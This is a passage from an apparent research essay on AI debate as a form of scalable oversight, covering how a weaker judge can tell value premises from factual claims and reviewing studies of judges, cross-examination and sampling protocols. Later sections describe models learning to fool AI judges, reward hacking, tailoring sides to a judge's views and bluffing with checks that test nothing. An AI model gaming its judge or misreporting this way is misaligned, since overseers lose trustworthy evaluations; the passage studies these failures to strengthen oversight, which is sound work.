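"Independently" means that a factual claim that has failed the first check is no more likely than other factual claims to fail the second. If the same weakness causes both failures, the second adds less evidence. In the extreme case, all 140 factual claims that fail the reversal test (20% of 700) are among the 175 that failed the first check. The chance that a claim failing both is a value premise is then 216 in 356, or about 61%, so the second test has hardly helped.

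The result also depends on what share of premises presented as empirical are actually evaluative, which nobody has measured. In the podcast interviews, the models classified about 16% of premises as evaluations in the debates over jobs and existential risk, and 26% in the debate over relationships, but these figures leave out any evaluations that passed as empirical. If 16% of the premises presented as empirical were evaluative, one failed check would raise the chance that a given premise is evaluative to 38%, and two independent failures would raise it to 73%.

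### When no fact seems to matter

Research on genetically modified food suggests that people can fail a reversal test without holding a value premise that no fact could override. In *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, Scott, Inbar and Rozin reported that 64% of Americans surveyed opposed genetically modified food, and that 71% of these opponents agreed it should be prohibited no matter the risks and benefits. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025) later found that the share who agreed was higher among opponents in the United States (81%), Germany (87%) and France (93%).

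Taken literally, these answers mean that the respondents would stay opposed even if every fact about safety and usefulness were reversed. Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, reanalysed the data from the first survey and disagreed. Among the opponents who said risks and benefits didn't matter, those who saw more risk wanted more regulation, and the link was at least as strong as among other opponents. Gray and Schein think these people couldn't imagine a world in which the food was safe and beneficial. They compare the survey question to asking whether child prostitution should be banned however great its benefits. Most people would say yes, but they can't imagine any benefits, and they object because it harms children.

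The link between risk and regulation doesn't show that people oppose the food because of its risks, since people who object on principle may also come to believe that it is dangerous. Supporters of the death penalty similarly tended to endorse every reason on their own side. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food “Morally Absolutist”?* offers more direct evidence from five studies of the question used to identify absolutists. Most apparent absolutists had misunderstood the question or couldn't validly answer it. Clarifying it and screening out those who couldn't answer cut measured absolutism to near zero. When the researchers helped opponents imagine a world in which the food was safe and useful, most were willing to welcome it.

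Inbar and colleagues found other signs of moral conviction in their 2025 surveys. For example, opponents who disregarded consequences were more likely to think the amount of modified food didn't matter, so some of the opposition may be a matter of principle. But the studies that clarified the question give the judge good reason to suspect that a reversal test will produce many false alarms if the speaker doesn't really accept the supposition.

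The two tests could also go wrong together for this reason. If a debater claims that companions will harm friendships over three generations, nobody can observe the result in time, and a brief describing three harmless generations may be hard to believe. The claim could fail both tests even though it is entirely empirical, as in the calculation that ended at 61%.

The judge can catch some of these cases by reading the speaker's reasons. *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (2019) describes an experiment in which people heard a story about sibling incest that said nobody was harmed. Most condemned the siblings, and at first they tended to cite harms such as psychological distress. When the experimenter rejected those reasons, most still said the behaviour was wrong. They may have been defending a value, or they may not have believed the act was harmless. Royzman, Kim and Leeman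 (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, question the story's use as proof that moral judgments come straight from feelings.

A fresh copy of the model might recommend the ban because AI companions make people lonely, even though it was instructed to suppose that users are no lonelier. That copy has ignored the supposition, so the judge shouldn't count its answer. If the copy instead accepts the facts in its brief and recommends the ban because people ought to confide in other people, its reason is a value premise.

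The judge also can't rely on the debater's own label for a premise as factual or moral. Scientific American's *Why People "Fly from Facts"* describes an experiment in which 174 Americans read supposed scientific findings about same-sex marriage. Supporters and opponents alike were more likely to call the issue a matter of moral opinion when the findings opposed their views, and to say their opinions rested on facts when the findings favoured them. So the debater should have to label a premise before anyone knows how the evidence will turn out. If it says "this was always a moral question" only after losing on the evidence, the judge should hold it to its original factual claim and treat the moral claim as a new premise.

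### What to do with the premise

The four explanations call for different responses. Weinberg divided the dispute over supersonic airliners in a similar way. He thought scientists could settle whether more sunlight causes skin cancer. The effect of the aircraft's exhaust on the ozone layer was less certain, and he thought adversarial hearings might help there. Whether to build the aircraft was a political decision, because it depended on values. A judge can make the same kind of division for a single premise:

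| What the judge finds | Likeliest explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The condition is vague or unconnected, but the debater can name a better one | A factual claim with a badly chosen condition | Ask for the better condition and check it |
| The observation follows from the claim, but nobody can or will make it in time | A factual question that nobody can answer yet | Treat the claim as factual but uncertain, and ask for a probability with reasons |
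| No observation bears on the claim, but the debater offers a proof or a definition | A conceptual or mathematical claim | Argue it on non-empirical grounds, by checking the steps or looking for a counterexample |
| The debater can't repair the link, and the conclusion survives the reversal of every factual premise | A value premise | Restate it as a value premise and pass it to whoever may decide it |

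Treating a claim as factual but uncertain can still help decision-makers. In a later essay, Weinberg noted that an estimate of a rare accident's probability can be useful even if it is uncertain by a factor of ten. Engineers could roughly compare reactors with dams, which fail about once in 10,000 years of operation. They could compare two nearly identical reactors more reliably, because they only had to estimate the effect of the one part that differed. Similarly, a debater who can't say how much AI companions will affect friendships over thirty years may be able to argue that a companion app with a daily time limit would do less harm than the same app without one.

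Restating a value premise doesn't count against it. The debater can still argue that people ought to confide in people, and may persuade the legislature, but it can't present that claim as a research finding. The judge should record that the debater's case depends on the premise, so the legislature knows what it has to decide.

### The cost of each mistake

If the judge in the calculation called every premise that failed the first check a value premise, the judge would mislabel 175 of the 415 that failed and miss 60 value premises. Requiring a second failure would cut the mislabeled premises to 35 but raise the number of missed value premises to 84. Under the extreme overlap in errors, the judge would still mislabel 140 premises, and so would miss 24 more value premises to avoid only 35 mislabelings.

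When a value premise goes undetected, the legislature receives the debater's preference as a finding. Passing the check could make this worse, because a premise that passes looks safer. In the calculation, about one in ten premises that pass the first check are value premises.

Wrongly treating an empirical claim as a value premise takes a factual question away from the people best placed to estimate the answer, and it penalises an honest debater for taking on a hard subject. Suppose one debater admits that nobody can measure the long-term effect of companion apps before the vote, while its opponent names a figure for app sales that anyone can look up. If the judge rewards whichever condition is easier to check, the honest debater loses. Many such verdicts would probably train both systems to offer easily checked figures, whether or not they were relevant to the claim.

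A fairer rule would give no credit for an idle condition and would penalize a debater only for presenting one as a real test, not for admitting that no live condition is available. A debater might then try to hide a value premise by calling it a hard factual question, so the judge should still ask what people would see if they could look, as with the identical society.

The judge may also be able to withhold a confident verdict. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate research, describes a design in which debaters must support factual claims with evidence, such as scientific papers or code that the judge can run. The judge is meant to give a confident verdict only after hearing a fully satisfactory reason for the answer. A hard factual question could then end in uncertainty instead of a loss for the honest side, although a debater that was right but couldn't prove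 it still wouldn't win.

How sure the judge should be before calling something a value premise depends on which mistake would do more damage. If a false accusation were three times as bad as a missed value premise, the judge would need a probability above 75%. One failed check gives only 58%. Two failed checks give 86% if their errors are independent, which would be enough, but only 61% if their errors overlap heavily. Asking the debater to split or reword the premise does much less harm if the suspicion is wrong, so the judge can do that after a single failure.

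## Whether a weaker judge can run the checks on a stronger debater

A judge who waits for two failed checks before calling something a value premise still has to run both checks correctly. In an AI debate, the judge is less capable than the debaters by design, and the debater who named the observation usually knows more about the subject. If the judge has to take that debater's word that a trial is feasible, the reach check adds nothing to the debater's claim.

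### What the judge has to know

The reach check requires knowledge of methods and costs. A judge who has never planned a trial is unlikely to realise that ruling out a loss of even 18 minutes a week of time spent with other people would take about 35,000 participants.

To run the collection check, a judge needs to know how institutions work, such as how long an ethics committee usually takes to review a study. Little of this is in textbooks, and it changes from month to month. An AI judge without web access could get the check wrong just because a sponsor withdrew after the judge's training data ended.

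The link check takes both logic and knowledge of the subject. Anyone patient can remove the claim from a written derivation and see whether the prediction still follows. Deciding whether lonely people buy more companion apps is harder. AI judges had trouble with a similar task in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), where they looked for solutions to science problems that reached the right answer by a shortcut, without the reasoning the problem was meant to test. Most of their remaining errors were missed shortcuts on problems beyond the judge's own ability. Checking the solutions step by step was not an adequate substitute, because only about 42% of the solutions that a step checker flagged were shortcuts, and a shortcut carried out correctly has no wrong step to find. A derivation that leads to an idle condition can also have no wrong step.

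The reversal test requires less expertise, because someone can run it on fresh copies of the model and count the answers. But whoever writes the two briefs has to know which other facts to include.

### What the opponent supplies, and when it won't

The opposing debater knows about as much as the one who named the condition, and it benefits if the judge rejects that condition. It can often turn a hard question into an easy one. If it says "That trial would need 35,000 people, and a recent four-week trial had 2,028," the judge can check two figures instead of solving a statistics problem. The opponent can also point out that no trial register lists the study, or describe a year in which app sales fell and nobody's friendships improved.

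*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) concludes that, in theory, a judge can reach the correct verdict by inspecting very little of a debate's transcript, even for complex tasks. That result applies to questions with a definite yes-or-no answer, and it depends on an opponent who raises whatever objection would win.

An opponent that shares the value premise may never object to it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded four language models' opinions on moral and other contested questions before any debate. The models had stable priorities. For instance, they consistently put obeying the law above keeping a promise. Two debaters built from one model will probably share such priorities. If both value an evening with a friend more than one with a chatbot, the debater opposing the bar may dispute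 how many evenings people lose but never ask why the loss matters.

An opponent may also notice the value premise and prefer to leave it alone. Suppose it has been arguing that companions improve relationships. "Improve" contains the same kind of judgment as "degrade", so objecting to "degrade" would expose the opponent's own value premise. Both debaters know the studies better than the judge does, so both do better if the judge treats the dispute as a contest between studies than if the judge refers it to the legislature.

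Their silence could mislead a judge who follows the rules that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues drew up at OpenAI in 2019 and described in *Writeup*. Under those rules, the judge assumes that at least one debater is perfectly honest, and so can accept any claim on which both agree. This makes sense for the physics puzzles they were using, but in the companions debate it would lead the judge to treat an unexamined preference as an agreed fact. When both sides accept a premise containing a word like "degrade", the judge should ask, without waiting for an objection, what would prove it wrong.

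### Which judges gain from debate

No published experiment appears to have tested whether judges can use these checks to catch disconfirming conditions that test nothing. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) proposes that AI agents state, on request, the conditions under which a conclusion would no longer hold, but it doesn't report how well a judge could assess the answers. The available evidence comes from debates in which the judge only had to pick a side.

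The results for people are moderately encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports experiments with 507 participants, who judged arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known developments in science and technology. About half of them started with a false belief. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Questioning a single AI adviser that argued for one answer didn't help (51.3% before and 48.8% after). When the researchers pooled small groups' judgments and gave confident members more weight, accuracy reached 65.3%. These groups were still wrong about a third of the time, even though the questions were factual and had known answers.

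AI judges had more varied results. They started with more knowledge, so they had less room to improve. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85% to 79%, which could have been chance, and the accuracy of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation. On 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, a strong model proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The paper compared this with having the proposer defend its answer unopposed. In three of the five pairings of debater and judge, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. It made no detectable difference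 in the other two.

In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less on its own once the critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings can't establish a general rule, but a judge checking disconfirming conditions could plausibly fail in the same way. A judge who hears "that trial would take thirty years" needs to find out whether it would, not just note that the opponent disputes the trial.

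Later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference in this experiment, so one independent critique helped about as much as a longer exchange. The critic was also free to agree with the proposer. Whoever runs the companions debate could add a similar critic, assign it no side on the bar, and ask it only whether the named condition is live. That critic would have no reason to defend "improve" or "degrade", although it might share the debaters' values.

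The study by Carro and colleagues comes closest to the companions case, because its questions had no agreed answers. They began with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and kept the 145 on which every model's opinion stayed the same when the wording changed. A model then read a description of the judge, written to conflict with the model's own opinion, and chose a side to argue. The models often switched to the side that the judge seemed likely to favour, but rarely switched when they had no description. A debater that picks its side to suit the judge could presumably pick its disconfirming condition the same way, naming a large trial for a statistician and a survey of teenagers for a worried parent.

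The models won more often when they defended their own opinions. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments outside the debate, it preferred arguments that models had written against their own opinions, rating them clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to cite more evidence. So a judge can't infer that a debater's conclusion rests on the evidence just because the debater cites a lot of it.

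The judge in the debates, Claude 3.5 Haiku, also chose the same side about 85% of the time when different models argued the same question. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's own opinions played a large part, though some sides may have been easier to defend. A judge like this might pass a weak condition because it already agrees with the premise. The study used no human judges, and without correct answers it couldn't measure how often the judge was right.

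### Whether judges look for contrary evidence

A judge may know enough to run the checks and still not think of running them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) includes a prompt for an AI judge who questions a single adviser about a disputed factual claim. The prompt instructs the judge to ask for specific evidence, challenge gaps in the reasoning and probe inconsistencies. A judge could do all of this without asking what would count against the claim.

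In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason showed people the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and asked them to find the hidden rule the sequence followed by proposing sequences of their own. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" and tests 8, 10, 12 is told that the sequence fits, but doesn't learn whether the guess is too narrow. Only 6 of the 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule.

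In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models similar puzzles with up to 45 turns each. Qwen3-32B, reasoning before it answered, proposed about seven sequences that fitted its current guess for every one that didn't, and found the rule in 41% of the puzzles. When told to make each new sequence the opposite of the last one in some respect, it proposed about two that fitted for every one that didn't, and found the rule in 61%. Such instructions raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% for the models that reasoned first. Models that answered at once benefited less reliably, and one of the two prompts made several of them worse.

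A judge could use a comparable instruction: "Describe a world in which this premise is false, then say what people there would see that we don't." This takes little effort and leads directly to the link check. A debate is harder than the puzzle, though, because in the puzzle the answer is always a truthful yes or no.

Making a judge more suspicious can also cause false alarms. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* reports that when three AI judges looked for shortcuts in the same 300 solutions, Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26%, while GPT-5.2 flagged 46% because it treated rules meant to tighten the audit as permission to flag more. A judge who had just learned about idle conditions might similarly flag conditions that are not idle.

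People have trouble here too, even when they can do their own research. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 106 freelancers check answers from an older version of GPT-4 to questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Each person checked answers to 48 questions, searching online for about 20 minutes per question. They knew that the answers were usually but not always right (75% were). Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

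The freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, and neither group did better than someone who accepted every answer. After their research, both groups were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Still, when the AI was wrong, experts thought at least one of its suggested questions would lead a researcher towards the truth, though often fewer than half would. A debater that names its own disconfirming condition also tells the judge where to look, but unlike GPT-4, it has a motive to choose a place that won't hurt its case.

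An earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, with 192 people, gives some support to hearing both sides. Participants who read arguments for both answers before questioning the AI were no more accurate overall than those who only questioned it. But they were more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong, where a judge most needs an opponent.

### Stating the claim and questioning earlier copies

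Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI started with free-form debates between people and found that intelligent, motivated judges could not reliably pick the honest side, even after about an hour. The dishonest debater ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, or changed the subject. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, so they changed the rules.

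Under the new rules, each debater supports a stated claim with two to four smaller ones, and the opponent objects to particular claims. The debater must concede or contest each objection. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the judge decides the whole debate on the last narrow claim. In the companions debate, these rules would make it hard for a debater to answer a question about "degrade" with a speech about loneliness, because only one claim is discussed at a time.

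A claim can be stated explicitly and still be ambiguous. In a debate over a physics question about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, a dishonest debater said that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. An increase would make the water spill if "the iceberg" meant the ice and the air together, but their combined displacement doesn't increase. The debater answered each challenge with whichever meaning suited it. A debater could switch between meanings of "degrade" in the same way.

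Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination to deal with this. A debater may question a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate, before it knew how anyone would use the answer. The debater can put the question to about ten copies and show the judge any one of the replies. If the copies answer consistently, the opponent has committed itself to a meaning; otherwise, the judge sees the contradiction. These copies are easy to make with AI systems. In theory, cross-examination also extends the questions that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and is thought to be larger.

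An opponent could cross-examine copies of the debater about a disconfirming condition. Asking ten copies "What would prove you wrong?" may not reveal much, because even an honest debater's copies could name ten different relevant observations. It is better to ask a narrower question, such as "If the trial finds no difference in hours, will you still say that companions degrade relationships?" A copy that says yes has admitted that the trial doesn't test the premise. If the copies disagree, the debater may be evasive or may not know, since models are poor at predicting what would change their answers. Cross-examination can't expose a debater whose copies all name the same irrelevant observation, such as app sales, because it tests whether the answers agree, not whether they are relevant.

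The rules should also require each debater to fix its condition before the argument starts, and if possible before it learns anything about the judge. The debater then can't choose a condition to match the judge's interests or to avoid a weakness that the opponent has just found. Both sides should submit their conditions simultaneously, and later do the same with their objections. When debaters in the 2025 study spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six model pairings, so a debater who defends its condition last might win the point even if the condition isn't live.

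### Sampling an argument instead of reading it all

Sometimes the opponent knows that an argument is wrong but can't say where. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol that doesn't require the opponent to locate the error. In its example, Alice defends a piece of social science and Bob challenges it. Alice has to show that a statistical assumption is justified. Everyone agrees at the outset that the assumption is justified if most papers in the field are sound and support it. Alice says that two-thirds do.

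If Alice is wrong about the majority, she must have misreported at least one-sixth of all the papers. Bob picks a paper at random from those she listed as supporting her, so he has at least a one in four chance (1/6 ÷ 2/3) of picking a misreported one. Alice then breaks her claim about that paper into smaller claims in the same way. The debate continues until a question is simple enough for the judge to answer directly, and Alice loses if the judge disagrees with her.

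Had Alice said that 50 papers out of 99 support her, a single misreported paper would have been enough to reverse the result, and Bob would have had to check all 50. The protocol lets Bob show that an argument is this fragile, in which case Alice loses at once. A number called fractional block sensitivity, written *ρ*, measures the fragility. It is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If every step stays within a limit *ρ* and there are *d* levels, one run catches a false claim with a probability of at least

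1/*ρ*^*d*

With *ρ* at 4 and three levels, each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching Alice, so about 190 runs give a 95% chance of catching her at least once. If each claim splits into 99 smaller ones, the full argument contains about 970,000 questions for the judge, but the judge is asked at most 190 of them over 190 runs.

Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, not just on average, whatever the other debater does. They also prove that no protocol whose only information about human judgment comes from asking for answers can do substantially better. The guarantees require that Alice can break the question into parts without making the argument fragile, that she can answer those parts, that everyone accepts the rule for combining them, and that the judge's final answer counts as the truth.

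A written derivation for the link check is fragile in this sense, because every bridging premise has to be true. With five premises, *ρ* is 5, and if only one is false, Bob has a one-in-five chance of picking it. With 50 premises, Alice would probably exceed the limit and lose. A debater under these rules would do better to offer a short derivation, or several independent lines of evidence that don't all have to succeed.

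But the protocol does not protect against value premises. Suppose the debate ends by asking whether a friendship is worse if the friends phone each other less. The judge says yes, and the protocol treats that as correct. An honest debater wins by predicting the judge's answer, and nothing in the rules shows that the question was for the legislature to decide. The combining rule can also contain a value judgment. If both sides agree that studies of hours will settle whether relationships have got worse, they have already decided that hours are what matters.

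### Debaters that learn to pass the checks

Training changes the problem, because a system that argues thousands of debates before the same judge will learn what the judge accepts. In an experiment with no opposing debater, Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school mathematics and rewarded them according to an AI judge's opinion of their answers. The judge didn't have the correct answers. The table shows what happened to the smaller model under two judges, which differed in size:

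| Judge's size | Answers the judge accepted, before and after | Answers that were correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 57%, then 91% | 33%, then 25% |
| 7 billion parameters | 47%, then 58% | 33%, then 33% |

One accepted answer concerned three people who drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model worked out each number correctly, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A disconfirming condition could contain an error that is just as easy to miss. It could have a proper measure, threshold, date and source, but one bad step between the premise and the observation. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were generally fooled less, though Wang had too few pairs of models and judges to separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of the gap between model and judge.

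An opponent can slow the process by which a model learns to fool a weaker judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on harder mathematics with a weaker model as judge. When the model answered alone, the judge grew more approving while the answers got worse. When a critic attacked each answer, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model for correct answers instead of the judge's approval. Weakening the judge further made it easier to fool, but letting the first debater reply to the critic offset this.

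In early runs without a word limit, the critic's objections grew longer and it won almost every time, because length swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues solved this by setting limits of up to 150 words, but acknowledge that a critic may need more room to explain a subtle point. In a debate about disconfirming conditions, a critic without a word limit might learn to argue at length that every condition is idle, whether or not it is.

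If the judge gives credit for a measure, a threshold, a date and a source, training will produce debaters that always supply all four. They can do this without putting the claim at risk by choosing a threshold that the result is unlikely to cross, or by testing only the factual part of a claim that also contains a value judgment. To a judge working from the transcript, either condition would seem able to disconfirm the claim. A safety case that excludes value judgments would be weaker if it relied on checks that the debater had learned to pass.

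Training could also make the reversal test unreliable. A fresh copy of the debater has the same training, so it may have learned to recommend whatever makes the evidence look decisive. Copies saved before the debate training would be safer to question, but they may reason less well about the subject.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that stronger AI judges were less biased than weaker ones but still biased. When the answers appeared in a different order, the smallest judge changed its verdict in 32% of cases and the stronger ones in about 12% to 15%. Adding more judges won't necessarily help. In the paper's panels of copies of one Qwen3 model, the judges' errors had a correlation of at least 0.94, so an argument that fooled one copy would usually fool the rest. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

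### Collecting some of the evidence

The people running the debates can make bluffing riskier by investigating a random sample of the named conditions. In the simplest investigation, somebody spends a few hours looking for the trial in a public register, asking the statistics office whether its survey includes the question, and confirming that the sponsor exists. In a fuller one, they also obtain the data and check the debater's prediction. This works best with existing data, because the result can arrive while the debater is still in training.

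As a hypothetical example, suppose a debater gains one unit of reward when the judge accepts an idle condition as live. Investigators sample one debate in 20 and recognise an idle condition 80% of the time. A bluffing debater then has a 4% chance of being caught, so the penalty must exceed 24 units for bluffing to lose on average. If the investigators also wrongly condemn 5% of the honest conditions they examine, an honest debater expects to lose about 0.06 units per debate at that penalty.

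Investigating only one debate in 200 would raise the required penalty to 249 units. The honest debater's expected loss would still be about 0.06, because it depends almost entirely on the investigators' accuracy. Careful investigation of a few debates is therefore fairer to honest debaters than careless investigation of many. But a system caught only once in 250 bluffs gets very few penalties to learn from.

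Keeping a record across debates could help a judge detect exaggerated risk that no single transcript would reveal. Suppose each debater has to estimate the chance that its condition will count against it, and the average estimate over 200 investigated conditions is 30%. About 60 conditions should then count against the debaters. If only four do, the debaters have been choosing thresholds they expected to survive and exaggerating the risk. An honest mistake could explain one safe threshold but would be unlikely to explain nearly 200.

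Investigators would still need to apply the link check and the reversal test to the conditions they sample, because a debater can be defending a value premise even if it correctly predicts the hours lost every time.
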